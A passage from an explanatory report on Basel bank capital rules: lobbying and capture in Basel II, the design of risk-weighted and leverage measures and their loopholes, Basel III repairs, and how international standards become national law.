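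A risk weight helps determine who bears a loss, although it looks like just a measurement. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) gives an example from securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices. In 1999 the Committee proposed a risk weight of 20 percent for the slices with the highest credit ratings. At a capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank holding $100 million of them would have needed $1.6 million of capital. The final text of 2004 cut the weight to 7 percent for banks that used their own models, so the same holding needed only $560,000. If the slices lose more than that, the bank must find capital elsewhere, or its creditors and perhaps taxpayers will pay. A member of parliament who saw the change from 20 to 7 percent in a long annex would probably not recognise it as a decision about taxpayers' money.

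The people who understand such numbers often come from the industry or go to work for it later. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee when it reached the 1988 accord, co-founded the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for large international banks. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a bank in Chicago and was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. These connections affect who hears about a proposal first. *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (Lall, 2014) argues that access to officials' informal networks largely decides who sets the agenda. But the connections don't prove that either man favoured the banks, and a regulator who has never worked in a bank may be easier to fool.

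### Did the banks write Basel II?

By the late 1990s banks had found ways around the 1988 accord. For instance, it gave all corporate loans the same risk weight, so a bank could switch from safe borrowers to risky ones and earn more interest without holding extra capital. The Committee wanted a replacement that would at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system, treat competing banks equally and cover risks more fully.

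Lall argues that Basel II met none of them. Its main innovation was to let large banks calculate how much capital they needed using internal models, meaning their own statistical estimates of risk. Smaller banks, which could not afford such models, would use standard weights. In an American impact study published in 2006, minimum capital requirements fell by an average of 15.5 percent for banks that used the most advanced models. The Committee's own study that year estimated that requirements could fall by up to 26.7 percent for such banks and would rise by 1.7 percent for banks using the standard method.

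To explain this, Lall uses process tracing. He reconstructs the decision step by step from Committee papers, comment letters, press reports and interviews to see whether events happened in the order his theory predicts. His theory is that whoever arrives first has the most influence, because a proposal becomes harder to drop as people invest time and money in it. He expects this to happen when national legislators do not seriously examine the final agreement, and he expects the banks with the best contacts to arrive early.

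The IIF was asking regulators to recognise internal models by November 1997, almost a year before the Committee announced its review. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England warned of "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. The IIF published a report defending the models in February 2000 and continued to press its case in private. By the middle of that year, Lall reports, every member of the Committee supported the idea, and its working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF. The second draft, in 2001, set out the new approach in detail.

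Small American and Japanese banks and the central banks of India and China objected to that draft, but by then it was too late. An official of an American community bankers' association told Lall that the modelling approach was "already set in stone". When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Lall finds a similar pattern in the Committee's decision in 2001 to drop a proposed capital charge for credit derivatives after the derivatives industry's trade association lobbied against it. A former Committee member later admitted that "we went too far".

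The order of events fits Lall's theory well, and the regulators' early doubts make it unlikely that they would have adopted the same rule without the banks' lobbying. It is less clear that the banks captured them. The Committee already wanted requirements to follow risk more closely, and the banks offered a method that seemed to do this. Officials may have accepted a bad argument because it convinced them. Lall also concentrates on the parts of Basel II that turned out weak, where successful lobbying is easiest to find.

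Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews with people who helped make the same accord, and reached a different conclusion. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the regulators, but found that this access often gave them no influence, and that the influence they did have sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, Young (2010), *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, examined lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It combined process tracing with statistical analysis and a method for finding which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. He found that no single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and that conflict between parts of the industry strongly affected a campaign's chances.

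A count by the political scientist Roman Goldbach supports Young on how often the banks lost. He compared what each participant wanted from Basel II with what the final text contained. International banks got their way on 17 points and lost on 26. American regulators won 18 and lost 18, while the Committee won 28 and lost 17. But the count doesn't measure how much each point mattered, and the banks could lose most of their requests and still gain a lot if they won permission to use their own models.

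Lall and Young disagree less than they seem to. Lall started from the most damaging rules and asked where they came from, while Young looked at lobbying campaigns and asked how many worked. Their findings on internal models are also compatible. Young expects lobbying to be harder when businesses disagree, and small banks did disagree with large ones, but only after the Committee had decided. Goldbach notes that latecomers can still win if they raise enough alarm in their own country's politics, because under a unanimity rule one country's regulator can hold up the agreement. Commain (2022), a dissertation covering Basel III, likewise finds that lobbying succeeded only where the circumstances favoured it.

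Haselmann and colleagues took 30 issues from Basel II and Basel III and compared the positions of regulators from five major countries and the EU with those of the largest banks in each jurisdiction. Their figures are rough because the Committee keeps its members' positions secret. The researchers relied mainly on leaks to a trade magazine, *Risk.net*, and treated a regulator's silence as support or indifference.

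In their data, no regulator opposed a proposal that its largest bank accepted. When the bank objected, regulators opposed the proposal in 28 of the 36 cases where it objected more strongly than its foreign rivals, but in only 8 of the 83 where the large banks in every country objected equally. A regulator that simply did what banks wanted would have opposed the proposal in both situations. The pattern looks more like the competition problem, in which each country protects its own firms against foreign ones.

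But national interest does not fully explain regulators' support for their largest banks either. That support was no greater in countries where those banks mattered more to the economy, and it was strongest among regulators who had once worked for a large bank. Haselmann and colleagues also found that the Committee diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals, and was more likely to do so when a proposal affected countries' banks unequally. In such cases, lobbyists may need to persuade only one member to hold out.

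### Safeguards

Publishing drafts and comments lets outsiders see who asked for what, and researchers such as Lall and Goldbach depended on these records. This protects against capture only if consultation begins before the main choice is made. The small banks could comment on internal models, but only after the Committee had settled on them. The Committee could publish a short paper comparing the options before anyone writes a draft, and invite small firms and non-member countries to respond to it. It could also publish a record of its meetings with lobbyists, which would show who had early access.

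The Committee's Charter has no rule on conflicts of interest, so it's up to each member institution to set its own. A common rule could require representatives to disclose past banking jobs and wait before taking new ones. The finding about regulators who had worked for large banks gives some reason to try this, although a strict rule would also keep out people with useful knowledge. The ICH handles the problem by letting industry experts contribute openly but leaving the final signature to regulators. The experts still have influence, but everyone knows where it comes from.

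Impact studies help when an industry exaggerates the cost of a rule. In 2010 the IIF claimed that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce economic output in the United States, Japan and the eurozone by 3.1 percent by 2015. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated a loss of only 0.38 percent over five years. Their study was independent of the banks but not of the regulators, so outside economists should also be able to check such work. Impact studies are more useful before a rule is published. The studies that showed Basel II lowering capital requirements came out in 2006, two years after the Committee had published the accord.

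Political leaders can also force regulators to act. Lall reports that the Committee made no changes to Basel II in the first year of the financial crisis and began only after the G20 demanded stronger rules in November 2008. The IIF's managing director complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". Lall thinks the banks regained their influence once the details went back to the Committee. But his figures show that the minimum for the safest kind of capital more than doubled, from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, an increase the banks did not want.

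But politicians also have banks to protect. Goldbach found that national coalitions of politicians and firms were among the main influences on Basel II. Regulators may come under the same pressure. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of Germany's central bank called limiting how far internal models could reduce a bank's capital requirements "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later, he argued against such a limit "from a German perspective". Political sign-off may therefore work best if leaders set a clear aim at the start, such as keeping total capital from falling, and approve the final text only after an impact study shows that it meets that aim.

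## Writing a rule that can be measured and is hard to game

Once regulators agree on an aim, such as making sure banks can absorb their own losses, experts have to turn it into a number that a supervisor can check. The Basel Committee has rewritten the calculation behind its capital ratio twice, in Basel II and Basel III, largely because banks found ways to report a better ratio without becoming safer.

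### Four tests for a shared measure

A measure that regulators in several countries share needs four qualities. It should be observable, so that a supervisor can obtain the figure and someone else can verify it. It should be comparable, so that two firms running the same risks report the same figure wherever they are based. It should be hard to manipulate, because a firm that can easily improve its figure may do that instead of reducing the danger. And it should be tied to the harm, so that a firm with a better figure is safer.

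These qualities often conflict. A bank's branches are easy to count, but the number doesn't help predict whether the bank will fail. Supervisors would like to know the bank's true probability of failing next year, but nobody can observe it. Regulators have to settle for a measure between these extremes, whether they are assessing banks, drug residues in meat or the abilities of an AI model.

The simplest measure of a bank's safety compares its capital with its total assets. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the first Basel accord, gives three reasons for weighting assets by risk instead. Weighting allows fairer comparisons between banking systems with different structures, makes it easier to include off-balance-sheet business, and avoids discouraging banks from holding safe assets. An unweighted ratio discourages safe assets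 because it requires as much capital against a government bond as against a speculative loan of the same size.

### Basel I and its loopholes

The first accord had five risk weights. The table shows the main ones and the capital a bank had to hold against 100 million of each asset. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Asset | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
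|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 20% | 20 million | 1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 50 million | 4 million |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100 million | 8 million |

This ratio was fairly easy to observe. An outsider could roughly reconstruct the weighted assets from a bank's accounts. The Committee mainly emphasized shareholders' equity and published reserves, partly because they were "wholly visible in the published accounts".

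The ratio was less comparable across countries because national regulators could choose which kinds of tier 2 capital to accept and could pick any weight from 0 to 50 percent for loans to their own local authorities. The drafters also had trouble defining which provisions, the money banks set aside for bad loans, should count as capital. The Basel Committee wanted to count them only if they were free to cover any future loss, but it admitted that supervisors could not always tell these from provisions already earmarked for loans that had gone bad. Its members gave themselves until the end of 1990 to propose a better definition. If they could not agree, such provisions could normally count for no more than 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Committee issued a more precise definition in November 1991. A cap like the 1.25 percent limit is useful whenever a definition is doubtful, because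 it limits the damage if firms exploit the definition.

The weights were only loosely tied to the harm. The Committee conceded that they involved "broad-brush judgements". Regulators could give the bonds of any OECD government a zero weight, and in 1988 the OECD included Turkey as well as West Germany.

A bank could also replace safe corporate borrowers with risky ones without needing more capital. Suppose it has lent 100 million to very safe companies and earns 0.5 million a year after expected losses. Lending to risky companies instead might earn it 1.5 million. Both portfolios require 8 million of capital, so the return on that capital rises from about 6 percent to about 19 percent. The bank's reported capital ratio stays the same, even though it is now more likely to lose all its capital.

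The bank could instead securitise its safe loans and keep only the slice that takes the first 4 million of losses. If its supervisor weights that slice at 100 percent like any other asset, the requirement falls from 8 million to 320,000. If a stricter supervisor demands capital equal to the whole slice, the requirement is still only 4 million. But losses on safe loans rarely exceed 4 percent, so the bank has kept nearly all of the risk.

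The accord also had a loophole for promises to lend. It counted half of a credit line if the line ran for more than a year, and none of it if the line ran for a year or less. A bank that promised a company 100 million for two years needed 4 million of capital. If it promised the same sum for 364 days and renewed the promise each year, it needed none.

### Basel II: a formula fed by the banks

A bank gains much less by switching to riskier borrowers if the weights rise with risk. The Committee's 1999 proposal would have lowered the weights for strong companies and set weights above 100 percent for some weak ones. After the lobbying described in the previous section, the final accord went further and let large banks estimate the risks themselves.

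A bank that uses internal models does not choose its own capital requirement. It supplies up to four inputs for each loan, and a formula in the accord turns them into a requirement:

- The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers of a given quality that the bank expects to default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during an economic downturn.
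- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including any credit it had not yet drawn.
- Maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years.

Banks using the "foundation" version of the approach estimate only the probability of default and take the other figures from the rules, while those using the "advanced" version estimate the other figures too.

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the expected loss. If a bank lends 100 million to large companies with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 45 percent, it should expect to lose 450,000 in an average year. It is supposed to cover this from interest and provisions. Capital is for the unexpected losses of a very bad year, and the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out how to calculate it:

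K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital required as a share of the exposure. N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number into a probability, and G is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a number. The 0.999 is the confidence level, which means that losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average. The Committee set it so high partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

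R measures how strongly a borrower's fortunes depend on the economy. For large companies it is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 0.24 for the safest borrowers to 0.12 for the riskiest, whose troubles tend to have causes specific to them. The last symbol, b, adjusts for maturity, since a long loan gives the borrower more time to weaken. It equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², where ln is the natural logarithm.

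For the loans above, with a maturity of 2.5 years, R is 0.193 and the N term is 0.140. This means that borrowers with a 1 percent chance of default in normal conditions would have a 14 percent chance in an extreme downturn. With a 45 percent loss on defaulted loans, the bank would lose 6.3 percent of the exposure. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45 percent leaves about 5.9 percent, and multiplying this by the maturity adjustment of 1.26 gives a K of 7.39 percent. The bank therefore needs 7.39 million of capital. Multiplying that by 12.5, the inverse of 8 percent, gives risk-weighted assets of 92.3 million.

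The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of default, keeping everything else the same.

| Estimated probability of default | Capital for 100 million | Equivalent risk weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.57 million | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2.37 million | 30% |
| 0.5% | 5.57 million | 70% |
| 1% | 7.39 million | 92% |
| 5% | 11.99 million | 150% |

Under Basel I, every row would have shown 8 million. If the estimates are right, the new requirement is much more closely tied to the harm. But outsiders can no longer work out the requirement themselves, and even a supervisor with full access to the bank may not be able to verify the estimates.

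Suppose a bank follows 200 very safe borrowers for five years. If their true probability of default is 0.1 percent a year and defaults are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that none will default. If the true probability is 0.05 percent, the chance is 61 percent. Five years without a default would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, yet a bank that uses the lower one needs a third less capital.

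The Committee also gave up some accuracy to keep the formula usable. It wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, because accounting for the rest of the bank's portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula therefore assumes that every bank has spread its lending widely. A bank that lends only to property developers gets the same K for a given loan as a bank that lends to every industry, and its supervisor has to address the extra risk of concentrated lending separately.

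The Basel Committee limited the fall in capital at first. A bank using the models had to hold capital of at least 95 percent of its requirement under the 1988 rules in the first year, 90 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third.

### Asking banks to rate the same borrowers

At the height of the 2008 crisis, many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios. Among 67 large banks in mid-2012, average risk weights ranged from 11 to 62 percent. Some of that spread was legitimate, because a bank with mostly mortgages should have lower weights than one with mostly company loans. The Committee needed to know how much the weights would still vary if every bank held the same assets.

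*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes how the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies that borrow. Each bank reported its estimate of the probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had exposure. Banks on the advanced approach also reported their estimates of loss given default. Limiting the reports to borrowers to which a bank had exposure meant that the banks mostly had to report estimates they already used to calculate their capital, not figures invented for the study.

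The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how risky each one was, and above all about how much they would lose in a default (loss given default, or LGD). For many governments, the middle half of the banks' LGD estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. The capital requirement, K, rises in direct proportion to LGD, so a bank that estimates 20 percent needs less than half the capital of one that estimates 50 percent for the same bond. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

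To see how this affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank started with a ratio of 10 percent. It then replaced each bank's risk weights for governments, banks and companies with the group's median weights. The most lenient bank's ratio would have fallen by 2.2 points to 7.8 percent, and the strictest bank's would have risen by 1.8 points to 11.8 percent. For 22 of the 32 banks, the change would have been under one point.

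The study gives only limited support to the suspicion that banks deliberately underestimated risk to save capital. Of the ten banks whose capital ratios would have moved by more than a point, only two would have seen a fall, and the other eight had been stricter than the median. Officials visited 12 of the banks and found more ordinary explanations for some of the outliers. Several banks had applied data from medium-sized firms to very large ones, and many had so few defaults to learn from that they relied on expert judgement. However, the median comes from the banks' own estimates. If they had all underestimated a risk by the same amount, the estimates would have shown no spread and the study would not have detected the error.

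The exercise also tested the models on governments and large companies, where they were weakest because such borrowers rarely default. The list covered more than 40 percent of the participating banks' exposure to governments but less than 10 percent of their company lending, so the figures for whole banks are rough. They still show that two banks with identical assets and capital could report ratios several points apart. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, a companion study of trading risks at 15 banks, found a similar spread.

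### The repairs in Basel III

Basel III kept the 8 percent minimum but changed what could count towards it. The 1988 text had already stated that subordinated debt cannot absorb losses unless the bank is being wound up, so it does not help supervisors who are trying to keep the bank open. Common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits) now must make up at least 4.5 of the 8 percentage points, and tier 1 capital as a whole at least 6.

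Regulators then added buffers above the minimum, because a bank that uses its minimum capital to absorb losses breaches the rule. The capital conservation buffer adds 2.5 percentage points of common equity that a bank may use in bad times, but the bank must limit payouts such as dividends while it rebuilds the buffer. Regulators can ask for a further buffer during a credit boom, and the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide need another 1 to 2.5 points.

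The new leverage ratio returns to the simple measure that the Committee had passed over in 1988. A bank needs tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of its total exposures, on and off the balance sheet, whatever their risk. A bank with exposures of 1,000 billion and an average risk weight of 20 percent has risk-weighted assets of 200 billion. Under the risk-based rule it needs 17 billion of tier 1 capital, or 8.5 percent including the conservation buffer, but the leverage ratio requires 30 billion. Shading its risk estimates further would not reduce the capital it needs. However, the bank could swap government bonds for riskier loans without needing more capital until its average risk weight passed about 35 percent, when the risk-based rule would require more than 30 billion. Regulators therefore need the risk-based ratio as well, to limit such swaps.

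A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its depositors all withdraw their money at once, and a capital ratio does not measure that risk. Basel III added two liquidity rules to address it. Under the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover its net outflows over 30 days of stress, as calculated under the rules. The Net Stable Funding Ratio covers a longer period and requires a bank to fund its long-term assets with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn quickly.

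The Committee restricted banks' use of internal models in the final part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel III* (2017) reports that the Committee ended their use for operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud or failed computer systems. It also stopped banks from estimating their own loss given default on loans to other banks and to large companies. Finally, it introduced the output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method.

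Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 billion by the standard method and 60 billion by its internal models. The floor raises the lower figure to 72.5 billion, so the 8 percent requirement rises from 4.8 billion to 5.8 billion. If the bank has 6 billion of capital, its reported ratio drops from 10 percent to about 8.3 percent. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, models can now save a bank at most 27.5 percent of the capital it would need under the standard method.

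The floor limits manipulation but doesn't prevent it. A bank whose honest estimate is 90 billion can still lower it to 72.5 billion. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a very low figure for one kind of loan can be offset by a high figure for another. Once a bank is at the floor, the standard weights determine how much capital an extra loan needs, so the bank has a reason to look for risky borrowers with low standard weights, much as banks did under Basel I.

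The standard method therefore had to improve too, which proved difficult. According to Risk Control Limited (2020), a consultancy, the Committee proposed in December 2014 to base the weights for company loans on figures such as a borrower's revenue and debt. These figures are easy to observe, but they vary between industries and countries for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness. The Committee dropped the idea. It was just as slow to settle the level of the floor. It first proposed a floor in 2014 and mentioned a range of 60 to 90 percent in 2016.

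Under the timetable in the Basel standards, the floor starts at 50 percent in 2023 and rises in steps to 72.5 percent in 2028. It would not affect the bank in the example until 2026, when a floor of 65 percent would require 5.2 billion. According to the Basel Committee, the floor was in effect in about 80 percent of its member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. But the American proposals described in Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* would leave out trading risks that banks still model.

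### Crude rules or complicated ones

Each way of measuring capital passes some of the four tests and fails others.

| Measure | Observable | Comparable | Hard to manipulate | Tied to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I ratio | Largely, from published accounts | Fairly, apart from national choices | No, banks could add risk within a weight | Loosely |
| Ratio from internal models | The result is, but most inputs are not | Less so, as the 2013 study showed | No, low estimates are hard to disprove | Closely, if the estimates are right |
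| Leverage ratio | Largely | Fairly, where accounting rules match | Hard to understate, but banks can choose riskier assets | Loosely |

Banks can get around a simple rule by changing what they own, which other people can often see. To get around a complicated rule, they can instead change an estimate, and only a supervisor with the bank's data has much chance of noticing. Complicated rules also favour firms that can afford to use them. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, an article on an economics blog, estimates that only about 100 banks worldwide build their own risk models.

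The best argument for complexity is that a crude rule can make firms more dangerous by rewarding them for taking risks it does not count. The Committee also sees some value in differences between banks' models. If every bank measured risk the same way, they might all sell the same assets at the same time. This resembles Romano's objection to harmonised rules, and it means a perfectly comparable measure would not be ideal either.

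It makes sense to let firms use their own estimates when a supervisor can quickly check them against actual results, and to fix the numbers otherwise. A bank with a million credit card customers sees thousands of defaults a year, so a supervisor will soon discover if its forecasts are too low. With a few hundred very safe borrowers, that may take decades. The 2017 reforms moved partway toward this approach by restricting models for lending to large companies and banks but keeping them for ordinary retail lending.

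The other way to limit gaming is to use several measures with different weaknesses. The leverage ratio or the output floor may still constrain a bank that understates its risks, while the risk-based rule requires more capital from a bank that holds many risky assets. Using several measures makes the rulebook longer and leads to more argument over which requirement should bind. This seems worthwhile where one measure has already failed, but adding a rule for every loophole would eventually make the system too complex for supervisors to follow.

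### Testing a draft on real banks

Quantitative impact studies let drafters find some problems before a rule takes effect. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) calls such studies "an essential element" of the Committee's work on trading rules. Banks enter their own figures in a workbook, and national supervisors collect the results. The Committee's staff then compare each bank's capital requirement under the draft with its current one. If the change is too large, too small or very uneven, the members can adjust the weights before they publish the final text.

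The Basel Committee collects data for this purpose twice a year and, according to its *Basel III monitoring and QIS*, adds worksheets for policies it is still developing. It can also test whether a draft gives consistent results. In the 2014 exercise, it used a test portfolio to examine an October 2013 proposal for modelling trading risks. If banks report very different requirements for the same positions, the draft probably leaves too much to their judgement.

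One such study, the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), covers 150 banks, 101 of them large and internationally active, at the end of June 2025. Fully implementing the final Basel III rules would raise the large banks' minimum tier 1 requirement by an average of 1.7 percent. The average requirement would fall by 1.7 percent in the Americas but rise by 1.0 percent in Europe and 3.9 percent elsewhere. Such figures help negotiators see who would bear the cost, but they also give each country specific grounds for objecting.

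An impact study can overstate how hard a rule will be to meet, because it assumes that banks do not react. A-Team Insight's *BIS Releases Basel III Monitoring Report 2019* (2019) reports that large banks were 23.5 billion euros short of the final Basel III requirements at the end of 2018. That shortfall was almost 75 percent smaller than the one in the study of end-2015 data, mainly because the banks had more capital by 2018. By June 2025 the shortfall for large banks was 0.8 billion euros.

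The same assumption makes these studies poor at finding loopholes. A study applying Basel I to banks' existing loans would have shown how much capital they needed, but not that they would later turn to riskier borrowers or 364-day credit lines. The figures also come from banks that take part voluntarily and have an interest in the outcome. Drafters could also pay experienced bankers to look for the cheapest way to meet the draft rule without reducing risk. If these bankers found one within a few weeks, the banks would probably find it too.

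## Turning a non-binding standard into national law

A bank can ignore a Basel standard without breaking any law until its own country makes the standard binding. Countries can do this in several ways, and each gives someone in the country a chance to change the text.

### Five routes into domestic law

In the United States, bank regulators can usually adopt an international standard by issuing a rule, without a new statute. In a 1983 law, Congress asked for similar capital rules abroad and also let the regulators set minimum capital at home. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and then issue a final rule with their reasons. A bank can challenge the final rule in court. The agencies proposed their version of Basel III in June 2012 and finished it in July 2013, after receiving more than 2,500 comments. They dropped higher risk weights for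 some mortgages after small banks objected.

Congress can also limit what regulators copy. Under Basel's standard method, the weight for a company loan depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2010, after rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, Congress ordered regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. The regulators therefore kept a weight of 100 percent for nearly all company loans, as in Basel I.

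The EU adopts such standards through legislation, which the European Commission proposes and the European Parliament and member governments amend and pass. The Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, which put much of Basel III into EU law, applied directly to banks in every member country from January 2014. Lawmakers added a discount that Basel III did not contain, under which banks multiply the risk-weighted amount of loans to small and medium-sized firms by 0.7619. This factor is 8 divided by 10.5, so the discount cancelled out the new 2.5-point conservation buffer for these loans. The regulation also left more than a hundred choices to national authorities. How they use such choices depends partly on past practice. *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour* (Quillin, 2004) compared 18 developed countries and found that how strictly each interpreted the 1988 Basel accord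 was influenced by how strict it had been before.

A law can also refer to an international standard without copying it. American rules on hazardous cargo let shippers follow ICAO's instructions for carrying dangerous goods, such as lithium batteries, by air. The rules name a particular edition and add some American conditions. ICAO issues a new edition every two years, and the Department of Transportation has to amend its rules to adopt it, which gives officials a chance to object to changes. A law could instead refer to the standard "as amended from time to time". That would save work, but it would let an international committee change domestic law without anyone at home approving it.

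For food, the pressure to adopt Codex standards comes from the SPS Agreement, a trade treaty covering food safety and animal and plant health. It requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their import rules on international standards where these exist. Countries that follow Codex have a ready defence if their rules are challenged at the WTO. A country may set a stricter rule, but it must justify that rule with a scientific risk assessment.

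The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested how much weight voluntary Codex food standards carry under WTO rules. In 1995 Codex members voted 33 to 29 for standards that allowed several of the hormones, and the United States and Canada then challenged the ban. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the EU could aim for more protection than Codex offered, but that it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, which made the voluntary standard expensive to ignore. But the WTO treaty restrains import rules that are too strict and does little about a country whose own food rules are too weak. Bank regulators worry mainly about lax rules abroad, so they could not simply copy it.

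Vehicle regulators use mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approval as if it were its own. They do this under a 1958 UN agreement. The agreement is a treaty, but each member country chooses which of its more than 150 technical regulations to apply and can drop one with a year's notice. If the Netherlands and Japan both apply the regulation on headlamps, a manufacturer can have a headlamp tested and approved in the Netherlands and sell it in Japan without a second approval. Each country also decides which laboratories are competent to do the testing. A manufacturer can look for the most lenient authority, so a country that finds faulty products carrying another's approval may stop their sale. The United States has not joined. Its manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks some later, so there is no prior approval for other countries to recognise.

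### Why countries adopt rules they had no vote on

According to Simmons, all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements had some capital requirement for banks by 1994, and 92 percent reported a risk-weighted approach like the Basel accord's. Yet only twelve countries had negotiated the accord. Quillin points out that it spread without an enforcement mechanism or any systematic political campaign.

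Part of the explanation is the market pressure that Simmons describes, since banks from countries with weaker rules look like risky partners. China's state-owned banks, for example, championed Basel II because it helped them attract foreign investors, improve their credit ratings and expand abroad (Jones and Zeitz, 2017, *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*).

Banks that want to expand abroad also have to satisfy foreign supervisors. Before a bank opens a branch, the host country's supervisor checks whether the bank's home regulation is adequate, usually by comparing it with Basel standards. If it isn't, the bank may have to set up a separate subsidiary. That costs more, because a bank with branches can raise money wherever it is cheapest and lend it wherever it earns most. Jones and Zeitz describe access to the markets of Basel Committee members as a major reason why South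 Korea and Taiwan adopted the first accord. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, uses the same two countries to challenge the theory that market forces lead countries to converge on international standards. Both explanations involve access to foreign business, but a supervisor who refuses a branch is using legal power, and that pressure would exist even if investors paid no attention to Basel.

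The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank added to the pressure after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Walter (2008) recounts in *Governing finance* that the G7 governments gave them the job of spreading international financial standards. The IMF could offer advice and assessments to any member and attach conditions to its loans. Indonesia set its banks a minimum capital ratio of 4 percent by the end of 1998, 8 percent a year later and 10 percent by the end of 2000. Simmons cites an estimate that recapitalising the banks would cost nearly 15 percent of the country's GDP.

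Regulators also have professional reasons to copy international standards. An international text spares a small agency the work of designing its own rules, and a supervisor who followed international practice is harder to blame if a bank fails. Supervisors who share responsibility for a bank work together more easily when they use the same concepts. Jones and Zeitz (2019) argue in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* that such specific ties to other countries matter more for adoption than a general openness to foreign finance.

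Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, tested some of these explanations by comparing the economic and political features of 107 countries with whether they implemented the 1988 accord. Market forces explained only part of the pattern. The most consistent finding was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. Ho also found some evidence that corruption and divided government, in which rival parties control different branches, made implementation less likely.

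Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to comply, possibly because a crisis leaves banks short of capital just when the rule would require them to raise more. A later article with the same main title, *Compliance with International Soft Law*, used a neural network to predict adoption and again found that more democratic countries were more likely to adopt the accord. Savings rates and government effectiveness also helped predict adoption. Both studies report correlations, so neither proves that democracy leads a country to adopt the accord.

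### When others follow the dominant centre

Simmons offers a more general explanation. In her account, a dominant financial centre (the United States, often together with Britain) changes a rule for its own reasons and keeps the change even if other countries refuse to follow. Whether they copy the rule depends on what they gain by it, and whether the dominant centre pressures them depends on how much their refusal would harm it. She illustrates each combination of these two factors with a case from the 1980s and 1990s.

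| | Refusal does the centre little harm | Refusal does the centre serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Accounting rules for companies selling shares: markets spread the rule, and international bodies matter little | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help |
| **Others gain by refusing** | Sharing information on securities fraud: little harmonisation expected | Money laundering: the centre applies political pressure, usually through an international body |

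The accounting case shows that a large market may need to apply little pressure for foreign companies to adopt its rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz first restated its accounts under American rules so that it could list its shares in New York, a 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Other European companies also accepted the cost of changing their accounts to reach American investors. American regulators had little reason to support an international accounting body, since bad accounts in Germany did little damage to American markets. But later events did not fit Simmons's argument. The EU, a second large market, gave countries an alternative to copying American rules when it required its listed companies to use international accounting standards from 2005. Many other countries followed, and in 2007 the United States stopped requiring foreign companies to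 restate their accounts if they used the international standards.

Countries could profit by refusing to adopt rules against money laundering. Bankers in Liechtenstein said even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness. In 1988 Congress told the US Treasury to get foreign banks to record cash deposits above $10,000, and it allowed the president to cut off banks that refused from the American payment system. The threat achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and American banks risked retaliation. Criminals could also move their money to other countries, so the United States and its allies turned to FATF, which could press many countries at once and later used public blacklists to do so.

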